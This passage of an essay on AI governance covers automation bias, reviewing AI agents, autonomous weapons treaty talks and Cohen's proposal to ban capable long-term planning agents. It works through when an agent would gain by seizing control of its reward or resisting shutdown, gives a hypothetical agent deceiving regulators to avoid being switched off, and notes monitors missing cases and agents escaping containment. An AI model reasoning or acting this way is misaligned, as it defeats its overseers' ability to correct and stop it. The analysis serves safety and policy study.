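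Advice from language models has a similar effect. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people, across three experiments, reasoning puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Some participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, participants with the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. In the third, paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate the pattern.

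On these figures, the assistant would improve people's accuracy on average if it was right more than about 38% of the time (15 ÷ 40), so relying on it could be sensible. But an overseer is needed for the cases where the machine is wrong, and in those cases people did worse than if they had never consulted it.

Doctors trained in AI can also be misled by its errors. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group's average score for diagnostic reasoning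 was 73%, against 85% for those who received sound advice, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, only that 20 hours of it was not enough to prevent the problem.

These experiments are limited as evidence about legal oversight. The puzzles had low stakes, the medical cases were on paper, and nobody had appointed the participants as overseers. Errors were also far more common than in a system anyone would willingly use. This may well make the results too optimistic, since people tend to become less watchful when errors are rare.

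### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, applied this kind of evidence to the law while Article 14 was still a draft. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found three approaches. Some policies prohibited decisions made entirely by machine, some required that officials keep the discretion to overrule the machine, and others included measures meant to make the human contribution meaningful, such as explanations and training.

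Green argues that all three rest on an assumption that the evidence contradicts. An agency can satisfy a ban on fully automated decisions by adding a person who does very little. Officials with discretion often follow bad advice, and they also overrule good advice, sometimes in ways that increase racial disparities. Explanations don't reliably help people tell good advice from bad, and may make them trust the machine more.

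He thinks such policies can do harm as well as fail to help, because they make it easier to adopt a bad algorithm. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, even though the company kept its method secret. The court reasoned in part that judges could always disregard the score. When something goes wrong under such an arrangement, the agency and the vendor can point to the official who was supposed to catch it. That official takes the blame without having had much control, a position Matthias thought unfair.

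Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using any algorithm for the decision in question. If its plan relied on human oversight, it would also have to provide evidence that people could oversee the algorithm. The public would then review the agency's case through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only if the case was approved.

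This proposal also has weaknesses. A public body can approve a weak case with little scrutiny, much as a tired official can, and the results of experiments with one version of an algorithm may not apply to the next. Green was writing about governments, and it is less clear who would review a private company's plans. But an agency can fail his test, which is an advantage over Article 14. If the agency could not show that any arrangement of people would oversee a system adequately, it would have to do without the system. Green's proposal could therefore lead agencies to refuse certain systems, though only case by case, and it would not stop anyone from building them.

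### Why agents are harder to oversee

The systems discussed so far give advice, which a person can consider before anything happens, but an agent acts on its own. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that people wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Any supervisor would have stopped the fish order, but one who reviewed the discounts one at a time might have approved many of them and discovered the problem only in the month's accounts.

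The AI Act may not require anyone to oversee such an agent under Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. Running a shop is not one of the eight high-risk areas the Act lists. Gardhouse and colleagues also find Article 14 poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people, even where it applies.

The number of actions is a problem in itself. Suppose that a company has *N* agents, that each takes *a* actions an hour, and that a reviewer needs *s* seconds to check an action. The number of reviewers it needs is

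*N* × *a* × *s* ÷ 3,600.

An online shop might use 20 AI agents to handle complaints. Every 30 seconds, each agent looks up an order, changes a record, writes to a customer or pays a refund. That makes 120 actions an hour for each agent and 2,400 for all of them. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds to see what an agent is doing and why, the shop needs 20 reviewers, who could handle the complaints themselves. A single reviewer would have a second and a half for each action, or could spend the full 30 seconds on one action in twenty and leave the rest unchecked.

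Hiring all 20 reviewers might not work either, because their job would be much harder than the one the students had in the flight simulator. If one action in a thousand is harmful, each reviewer will see a harmful one about once every eight hours, after approving roughly a thousand harmless ones.

Checking actions afterwards would avoid the delay, but some actions can't be undone. A manager can reverse a bad score before the interviews, but nobody can unsend an email or count on recovering money that a fraudster has withdrawn. Chin and colleagues list slow reactions and late information among the ways people lose control. It can also be hard to halt an agent "in a safe state", as Article 14 requires. If someone stops an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database, some records may end up in neither place.

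### What could restore oversight

None of this proves that people can't control a team of agents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that even if capability grows faster than control, existing safeguards may still leave an adequate margin. That depends on what the system may do, how bad the results could be, and whether people can still intervene in time. Supporters of oversight can accept the arithmetic and reply that nobody should try to review every action.

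One alternative is to limit what the agents can do. The shop could cap each refund at £50 and give the agents no access to customers' card details. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an executive at a software company argues that businesses should know exactly which passwords and systems each agent can reach, so that they can withdraw one agent's access without shutting down everything else. Such limits work at the machine's speed and don't depend on anyone's attention. They restore the power to restrict a system, but they don't improve its choices within those limits. Twenty agents that each pay 30 wrong refunds of £50 in an hour would cost the shop £30,000. Limits can also fail, as they did when the agents that reached Hugging Face got out of an environment meant to contain them.

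A second reply is to have people review only the actions that matter. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface appeared to be irreversible. If that held for the shop, a single reviewer would check about 19 actions an hour and could spend three minutes on each. The true share would probably be higher, since the agents send emails and pay refunds all day, but even at 10% the shop would need only two reviewers, each spending 30 seconds an action. This gives people back the time to judge, but it doesn't let them see harm that builds up from small steps, like the vending machine's discounts. A person or a system also has to decide correctly which actions matter.

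Companies increasingly use another AI to oversee their AI systems. Anthropic reports in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but the company worried that people had stopped reading them, so it built an automated monitor to block risky actions instead. The monitor missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. A monitor can check every action and doesn't get tired, but people who rely on it to tell them when to look may miss what it misses, like the students who missed many of the events their computer failed to point out.

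Training can help an overseer learn a system's limits, which she needs to know to answer for it, but it can't give her more than a second and a half per action. How an employer sets up the work may matter as much as training. In *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggestions from an AI. When participants had to correct any error they flagged, they put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who liked it. An employer could therefore choose sceptical reviewers and let them reject an action without having to repair it.

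The shop could also test its reviewers and its monitor by slipping fake harmful actions into the queue and counting how many they caught. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags, to keep screeners alert and to find out how many weapons they miss. The test would give the shop the kind of evidence Green wants, at least for the kinds of mistakes someone had thought to plant.

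## Autonomous weapons: forbidding some types and regulating the rest

Weapons are the only field in which states have negotiated over whether to forbid types of system because people could not control them. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

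Most states that want a protocol on autonomous weapons favour a two-tier approach, which would forbid some types of weapon and restrict how armies use the rest.

### What each tier would cover

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, would forbid autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't predict and limit, and autonomous weapons that target people. The ban on unpredictable weapons would mostly apply an existing rule against attacks whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires, but the ban on weapons that target people would be new.

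The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends the new ban. The ICRC finds it hard to picture a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also warns that armed groups and criminals might acquire these weapons, and that police forces might adopt them, although human rights law lets police use force only as a last resort. According to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, someone could in theory program a swarm of drones to kill everyone carrying a poster.

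The second tier covers all other autonomous weapons. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE on LAWS), would have states limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon may carry out by itself. Under the draft, someone must be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and the weapon must not significantly change its own mission without human intervention. Each limit reduces what a commander has to predict. An officer who sends a weapon to destroy radars in a small patch of open sea for ten minutes has far less to predict than one who releases it over a city for nine hours.

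The ICRC would also limit these weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and radars, which remain military objectives however they are being used at the time. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time the weapon reaches it.

In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for an explicit ban on systems that "inherently lack meaningful human control". This proposed ban is the closest the weapons debate comes to the limits some people want for AI in general, and it is also the hardest of these bans to apply. An inspector can check whether a weapon's target profile describes a person or a tank, but how predictable its effects are depends on where it is used. A weapon that is predictable in a desert may be unpredictable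 in a market town, so a ban on unpredictable weapons is partly a rule about how people use them.

### How much control for which weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that no single level of control suits every weapon. The Dutch government once proposed that the control commanders exercise when planning an attack is enough. That may be true for a strike on a bunker at a known location, but if a weapon searches for hours, civilians can walk into its path after the attack is planned. A rule against all autonomy would forbid missile defences that hardly anyone objects to.

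Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that a person must fill three roles in the use of every weapon. As a "fail-safe actor", the person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or doing excessive damage. As an "accountability attractor", the person has enough knowledge and control for a court to convict them fairly if the weapon does something that would be a war crime. As a "moral agency enactor", the person, rather than a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives. How much control these roles require varies with the weapon and its use.

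Some warships have a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The gun picks its targets and fires by itself, because a person would be too slow to approve each shot, but an officer watches and can stop it. The officer knows what ships and aircraft are nearby and can leave the gun off when an airliner is approaching, so a person can act as the fail-safe. Accountability is also fairly clear, because the officer chose to switch the gun on in a known place and against a known threat. And shooting down a missile doesn't involve deciding whether a person lives or dies. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this kind of supervision may be enough for such defences.

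They also warn that supervision becomes a formality as weapons get faster. A missile attack is so fast that the officer's veto may already be nearly a formality, and the decision about when to switch the gun on probably matters more. The gun is acceptable largely because of what it shoots at and where.

Suppose an army releases a drone over a town to find and kill enemy fighters for the next six hours. It recognises them by their rifles and the way they move. The drone may meet a fighter who throws down his rifle, or a boy with a toy gun. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that in tests, image-recognition software has mistaken turtles for rifles, an error no soldier would make. Only a person reviewing the drone's choices could catch such errors. Even if the drone made fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, it would make different ones, and a person could prevent some of them.

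The commander could also plausibly say that she had not foreseen the boy. She could answer for the drone only if she were confident that the town would stay much as she pictured it for six hours. The philosopher Susanne Burri holds that a conscientious commander would use such a weapon only where she knew that killing would be justified, and that one who used it anywhere else would be responsible. That seems right about moral blame, but Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that a war crimes conviction requires intent or knowledge, and a commander who was merely too optimistic may have had neither. In the fighter's case, nobody decided to kill him in particular.

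The drone therefore fails on all three counts, and better planning would not change that. By default, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a high level of human control over choosing and attacking targets. States could permit less control only by agreeing internationally on exceptions for specific weapons and uses, such as the ship's gun.

Under this model, a state that blocked agreement would leave its weapons under strict control, whereas at present it keeps them free of new rules. But states would first have to agree to make strict control the default, and those with the most to lose could refuse.

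### The American standard and the case against new law

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023, requires that commanders and operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target. A commander can exercise judgment before launch by deciding that a particular weapon will behave lawfully in a particular place. Like Amoroso and Tamburrini's model, this standard varies with the weapon and its use. But each state decides for itself what is appropriate, so the United States could approve the drone in the town without any other state's agreement.

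The military case for such freedom rests partly on speed, as with the ship's gun, and partly on communications. A drone can't receive permission if the enemy has jammed its radio link, and an army that requires permission may lose the drone. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has also made a humanitarian case, suggesting that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or anger and can hold their fire for longer. He acknowledged "daunting problems", including building machines that could tell targets apart well enough.

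Russia made a similar argument in September 2026, at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war and that existing law fully covers them. Russia accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. A Russian diplomat had been blunter in 2023, observing that many delegations put human control first and then adding, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different" (CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*).

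The claim that existing law is enough is partly persuasive. If a weapon can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, using it is already illegal, and a new ban would only repeat existing law. If it can, a ban would take away a lawful weapon. A soldier may lawfully shoot at a trench full of enemy troops miles from any civilian, and it isn't obvious why a machine may not. The ICRC answers that some of those troops may be wounded or surrendering, and it sees little prospect of a machine reliably noticing. Better machines could therefore weaken the ICRC's case, though not the argument from dignity.

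The remaining issue is who judges whether a weapon is lawful. Under existing law, an army largely judges its own weapons, usually in secret. Austria told the same meeting that without common rules there would be a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

Some military researchers object to the word "control". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, point out that soldiers distinguish command from control. In Australian doctrine, command includes responsibility, authority and leadership, while control is the narrower task of overseeing how others carry out orders. Under "mission command", a practice with Prussian roots that NATO has adopted, commanders explain what they want to achieve and how much risk they accept, then let subordinates decide how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues think people should command capable machines in much this way,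 because demanding control amounts to micromanaging them.

That criticism applies to a rule requiring someone to approve every shot. It is less fair to Article 36, which asked for a human judgement on each attack, or to the tracking and tracing conditions, which don't require anyone to approve individual acts. Mission command also relies on subordinates who understand the purpose of an order and can answer for how they carry it out. If a lieutenant ordered to clear a village shoots prisoners, the lieutenant can stand trial. A machine can't, so either the commander answers for choices she deliberately left to it, or nobody does. Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines can meet several of mission command's principles only in some contexts.

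### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts had three years to draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty. It adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the later meeting that the agreed text defines lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that existing law applies to them, and requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that armies use them lawfully. The text also includes measures to reduce risk and to keep people responsible.

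The definition roughly covers a weapon that can identify, select and attack targets without a person intervening in those tasks. In a United Nations transcript of the group's last day, In den Bosch said that what matters is what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted wording based on what it was designed for. The definition includes a weapon that chooses its own targets from a category, such as any tank it finds, but apparently may not include one that attacks a particular formation its commanders have identified. States have fought over definitions because a ban with a narrow enough definition forbids nothing. According to Hepworth and colleagues, China publicly supported a ban in 2018, but on criteria so implausible that it is hard to see what weapon would have met them.

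The group cut a good deal from its text to reach consensus. Under the December 2025 draft, states were not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except for a few kept for training and developing countermeasures. Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that critics called the exception a loophole. By September the whole paragraph was gone. In den Bosch explained at the 3 September session that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, transcript). Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the loss of the paragraph.

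More cuts followed in the last two days. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The final text no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or whether weapons are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The American delegate had said his country's main concern was legal accuracy, meaning that the text should state existing law correctly and not present anything else as law.

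Delegations disagreed about how much of the two-tier approach remained. France and Spain said that the text kept it. Cuba said that it did not, and Brazil complained that the text did not recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, one of the two types the ICRC most wants to forbid. The other type, weapons that target people, was never in the draft. The remaining restrictions cover weapons that can't comply with the laws of war. Without the paragraph on manufacturing and the references to design, the text has become much more a rule about conduct than a limit on types of weapon. States would still review the legality of new weapons, so they could stop one before using it.

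The word "meaningful" had disappeared earlier, and the group's drafts referred instead to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In March 2026 delegations were still sharply divided over the draft, and several states wanted binding language requiring such judgement and control throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a post from the American military academy at West Point. Dropping "meaningful" seems to have been one of the concessions needed for consensus, because states that consider existing law sufficient don't want a phrase that might imply a new standard. On the last day, Türkiye put on record that "control" and "human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control.

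Human Rights Watch had said in January that the substance mattered more than the term. But in its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it also asked for "human" to apply to both "judgment" and "control". In the phrase "control and human judgment", "human" clearly applies only to "judgment", which could leave room for control by a machine.

### A mandate without a treaty

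By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations on a treaty, and 70 of them belonged to the CCW. In October, according to the Turkish news site Anews, 163 states in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. But the CCW's decision was up to its Review Conference, which opened on 16 November and needed consensus.

WGCU reported that the United States, Russia and Israel had indicated they would oppose binding rules, and the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. India had asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology. Singapore supported binding rules in principle, but thought a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that build these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty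 during the conference.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and will recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding (Anews). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

Supporters of a treaty have other routes. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of its members can call a negotiating conference. That takes 65 states, and 70 already wanted negotiations, though some of them may not want to call one over the objections of the United States and Russia. States could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did to ban landmines. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but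 over time it stopped deploying mines and reduced its stockpiles. A treaty may therefore influence major powers that don't join it, though probably more slowly than its supporters would like.

### Why states could ban blinding lasers

The CCW has already banned a type of weapon before armies had begun to use it in war. In 1995 its members agreed by consensus to prohibit blinding lasers. The protocol covers laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye. Armies may still use laser rangefinders and target markers, even if these sometimes blind people by accident.

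This ban was unusually easy to agree on. The forbidden weapon was defined by one purpose, blinding people, so states could distinguish it from useful lasers without much argument. Armies gave up little, because they had other ways to stop enemy soldiers and had not yet built their plans around this weapon. States also didn't have to predict whether it would go wrong, because the harm they objected to was its intended effect. The protocol has no inspectors, but a country would gain very little by cheating.

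Autonomous weapons lack most of these advantages. Armies already value them, and the same drone may be able to attack with or without a person's approval. This is presumably one reason the experts defined them by capability instead of purpose. A ban on weapons that target people would most resemble the laser ban, because it would be limited to a particular kind of victim and would still allow missile defences.

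AI in general has even less in common than autonomous weapons do with weapons already banned, such as blinding lasers. A single model can write software, advise a doctor and break into a computer network, so lawmakers would struggle to define a limit by the model's purpose. Its makers may not know what it can do until they have trained it. People who want to forbid some systems mostly fear that those systems will not work as intended, which is easier to dispute than what a blinding laser does. The expected gains are enormous, so a country that gave up a type of AI would worry a great deal about rivals secretly keeping it, and would want some way to check. The timing may be more favourable, since a limit could still apply to kinds of AI that nobody depends on yet.

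Even then, the laser ban would be an incomplete model. It forbids using and transferring the weapons but not building them, which is enough for lasers because they can't blind anyone while in storage. AI systems can do harm before they are deployed, as the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face did during a test.

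## The case for not building agents that people could not control

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, makes the best-developed argument for limiting which types of AI may be built. It proposes that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. The lead author is the computer scientist Michael Cohen, and his co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, the world's most cited AI scientist, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook.

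Cohen discussed the proposal in an interview with the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. The interviewer gave the article's definition of a long-term planning agent, which is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. An agent built to maximise a company's profits over twenty years would fit this definition, but software that plans a delivery route would not, because it plans only until the last parcel arrives.

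### How taking control could pay

Cohen's argument starts from reinforcement learning, a way of training software by giving it a numerical reward and letting it work out which actions bring more. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Marcus Hutter imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. An agent reads the number through a camera and receives it as its reward. From everything the agent has observed, the reward may depend on either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. A capable agent could test which is true by holding a paper with a different number in front of the lens. The reward would match the paper, and the agent would then get the most reward by controlling what the camera sees.

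Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make the point more generally in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. If people send an agent a large reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

People can still take the paper away or switch the agent off, so the agent also gains by removing their power to do so. Whether an attempt is worth the risk depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose that an agent earns 0.9 units of reward at each step if it does as it is told, because its work sometimes falls short of the full 1. It could instead spend 5 steps trying to seize control of its reward, earning nothing meanwhile. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.95, after which the agent gets 1 at every step. If it fails, people shut the agent down and it gets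 nothing more. Over a horizon of *T* steps, the agent can expect

complying: 0.9*T*

seizing control: 0.95(*T* − 5)

Seizing control is better when 0.95(*T* − 5) > 0.9*T*, which simplifies to 0.05*T* > 4.75, or *T* > 95. An agent that plans 10 steps ahead expects 9 units from complying and 4.75 from seizing control, so it complies. One that plans 1,000 steps ahead expects 900 from complying and about 945 from seizing control.

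The agent's ability matters as much as its horizon. If its chance of success were 0.99, seizing control would earn it more reward than obeying once its horizon exceeded 55 steps. At 0.91, the horizon would have to exceed 455 steps, and at 0.9 or below, obeying would always earn more. This is why the proposal covers only agents that are "sufficiently capable". People could raise the reward for obedience, and at 0.96 a step the agent in the example would obey at any horizon. But an agent learns from a reward only if the reward varies with the quality of its work, and people would have to keep raising the reward as the agent's chance of success rose.

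### What the argument assumes

Cohen's version depends on four assumptions about the agent:

1. It can come up with hypotheses about the world at least as well as people can.
2. It acts rationally under uncertainty, and gathers information when the information is worth more than it costs.
3. It doesn't rule out in advance that interfering with its own reward would pay.
4. It can experiment with its reward without great cost.

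The agent must also have a way to take control that works even when people try to stop it. Cohen stresses that this depends on the world as well as the agent. If people defend their computers and institutions well, the agent needs more intelligence to escape.

The worked example also assumes that the agent knows the odds, cares only about its average total reward, and values distant rewards as much as immediate ones. The last assumption matters because an agent that valued each step's reward at least 1.1% less than the previous step's would comply however far ahead it looked.

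The example also treats being shut down as worth zero, the worst possible result. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that, for one kind of idealised agent, shutdown is the worst outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best if they run from −1 to 0. Negative rewards might therefore make an agent accept being switched off, but they would also give it a reason to provoke shutdown instead of doing its work. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under mild conditions, agents will often try either to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed or to cause it to be pressed, even when this means giving up something else they value. Engineers would therefore need an agent with no preference about the button, and Thornley has proposed creating one by deliberately making its preferences incomplete.

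Cohen and Hutter go further and argue that an agent which had seized control would threaten human survival. It could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference, so it would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. This step is more speculative, because an agent that discounted the future or ignored tiny risks might stop once its camera was well protected. But the case for a limit doesn't depend on extinction. If people could no longer correct or stop the agent, they would already have lost the control that the limit is meant to protect.

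### Capable systems that the argument leaves alone

Not every powerful AI system has this incentive. Cohen has proposed an agent that works in a sealed room with a human operator and maximises only the reward it gets before the door opens. To leave, the operator presses a button that ends the episode and then opens the door. The agent may accurately predict how its advice could change the world outside, but nothing that happens there can affect its reward. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) proves that an idealised agent of this kind would learn to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, and would eventually find that interfering with the outside world gains it nothing. The proof depends on a formal assumption about how the agent learns, and the idealised agent could not run on a real computer. Cohen thinks engineers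 could build a practical version, but admits that an agent shut in a room would be inconvenient for many businesses.

He is also less worried about systems that imitate people. As an imitator improves, it becomes more like the person it copies, and a chain of imitators checking one another would resemble an ordinary organisation. Someone might still retrain such a system towards another goal and bring out abilities that were hidden while it imitated people.

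A limit based on Cohen's argument could therefore leave room for very capable AI, but it would also forbid some safe systems. Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless, even "magnificent", but says that nobody yet knows how to make one that could escape human control but wouldn't. He also does not think developers could test whether an agent would escape (CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, 2024), since a valid test might have to give it a real chance to do so. He would relax the limit once somebody could verify that such an agent was safe.

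### Do trained systems pursue reward?

The most obvious objection is that training a system with reward does not necessarily make reward its goal. A breeder who selects dogs for herding gets dogs that like to chase sheep but know nothing of the breeder's standards. Alex Turner, whose theorems show that most reward functions favour keeping options open in certain environments, has himself argued that trained systems do not optimise reward. If he is right, Cohen's third assumption could fail, because the trained system might never consider tampering with its reward or might have no interest in doing so.

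Cohen partly agreed about the chatbots of 2024. He called them weak reinforcement learners whose abilities came mostly from imitating human text. That has become less reassuring, because the next big advance came from systems trained to reason, partly through more reinforcement learning (Aguirre, 2025, *Keep the Future Human*).

Supporters of a limit can also make their case without the claim about reward. An agent that has learned some other long-term goal still can't achieve it if people switch it off or change the goal halfway. Clark (2026) calculates the loss in *The Veto Variable*. Suppose an agent's plan would achieve 100 units of its goal if nobody intervened, and there is a 10% chance that people will intervene and halve that amount. Their power to intervene then reduces what the agent achieves by 5 units on average (0.1 × 50), whether its goal is to make paperclips or to map the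 ocean floor.

This shows that the agent has a reason to weaken the override, but not how strong that reason is, and other considerations could easily outweigh it. Clark accepts that identifying an incentive is not enough to predict what an agent will do. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that randomly chosen desires would only bias an agent towards some of the behaviour people fear, and wouldn't make it more likely than not to promote its own survival. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár argue, more worryingly, that agents that learn a goal consistent with their training are likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. Their argument is mathematical, not experimental, and assumes that the agent has learned such a goal.

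The objection about reward therefore weakens the argument about many existing systems more than the argument about the agents Cohen would forbid. Those are agents that developers explicitly design to pursue long-term goals as well as possible, and companies have plenty of commercial reasons to want them.

### Would an agent welcome correction?

A more promising reply is that a sensible agent might want people to be able to stop it. Clark's calculation applies only to a "settled" agent, one that expects that an override would not teach it anything useful or correct its mistakes. An agent that is unsure what its goal should be may learn something from an instruction to stop, and even one that is certain of its goal may value people who catch its errors.

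Suppose an agent plans 1,000 experiments, and 100 of the plans contain a fatal mistake. Its overseers fix 80 of the bad plans but wrongly cancel 45 of the 900 good ones. Oversight raises the number of successful experiments from 900 to 935, so the agent does better by keeping its overseers.

Now suppose that the agent improves until only 10 plans in 1,000 are bad, but its overseers do not improve. They rescue 8 of the bad plans and wrongly cancel about 50 good ones, so about 949 experiments succeed with oversight and 990 without it. The agent has lost its reason to welcome correction because it became more capable. Better tools could help the overseers keep up, and the agent may be unsure what people want for longer than it is unsure how to achieve it. But an agent that already knew what people wanted would have little to learn from being stopped.

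*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) suggests that a capable agent might also accept correction because it needs people's trust to work effectively among them. But the paper also gives reasons to doubt this. Roman dictators were supposed to give back their emergency powers, but such arrangements tended to expand once the conditions that kept them stable weakened. Those rulers still depended on other people, whereas a superintelligent agent might be beyond any social pressure and so wouldn't need anyone's trust.

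Giving the agent a kind goal doesn't guarantee that people could control it either. Clark argues that an agent with a correctly specified goal of human welfare would have no reason to destroy humanity, but might still have a reason to manage the few people who could overrule it. For example, a public health agent might slant its reports to a dozen regulators because it expected them to shut it down for political reasons. If the agent simply added up everyone's welfare, the harm to twelve regulators would count for little against the health of millions. The agent would have less reason to deceive them if its goal treated people's say over how they are governed as part of their welfare, because the deception would then harm everyone, or if the regulators were unlikely to intervene, because the deception would then gain it little.

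A long-term agent that wants to stay under human control is possible, and Cohen's proposal allows for that possibility. It puts the burden on developers to show that they have built such an agent, and the example of the experiments suggests that they would have to show it again each time the agent improved.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the risks of AI, would limit systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He uses these three words as an alternative reading of AGI, which usually stands for artificial general intelligence. A chess program is extremely good at one task, a robot vacuum cleaner works without supervision but does little else, and a simple chatbot can discuss nearly anything but takes no action. Aguirre thinks the greatest danger, and much of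 the commercial appeal, lies in systems that are high in all three properties, as only humans have been so far.

He uses "full AGI" to mean a system that can do essentially all human intellectual work at or above the level of top experts, without help, which is more than any single person can do. Superintelligence would outperform even human experts working together. He would prevent the development of both, using measures that include caps on computing power, and have developers concentrate on AI tools that stay under people's direction.

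Generality makes a system harder to predict. Nobody can foresee every move of a strong chess program, but everyone knows it will play chess. With a general-purpose system, people may not know even what kind of thing it will do. If the system is also autonomous, its actions take effect without a person seeing them first.

In a later essay, *Control Inversion*, Aguirre writes that people have meaningful control over such a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires some form of understanding, overriding and stopping, but not the ability to change a system's goals. That omission matters far more for an agent that may pursue the same goal for years than for software that scores job applicants.

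Aguirre distinguishes control from *alignment*, which roughly means that a system's goals match what people want. A perfectly aligned system might do what people wanted even if they could not force it to. He gives three arguments that people could not control a superintelligence.

### Could people control a superintelligence?

Aguirre first argues that control sets people against the system. They would have to restrain something faster and more strategic than themselves, and he thinks they would fail no matter what restrictions they started with. He cites existing AI systems that have deceived people, resisted shutdown or pretended to share their trainers' aims.

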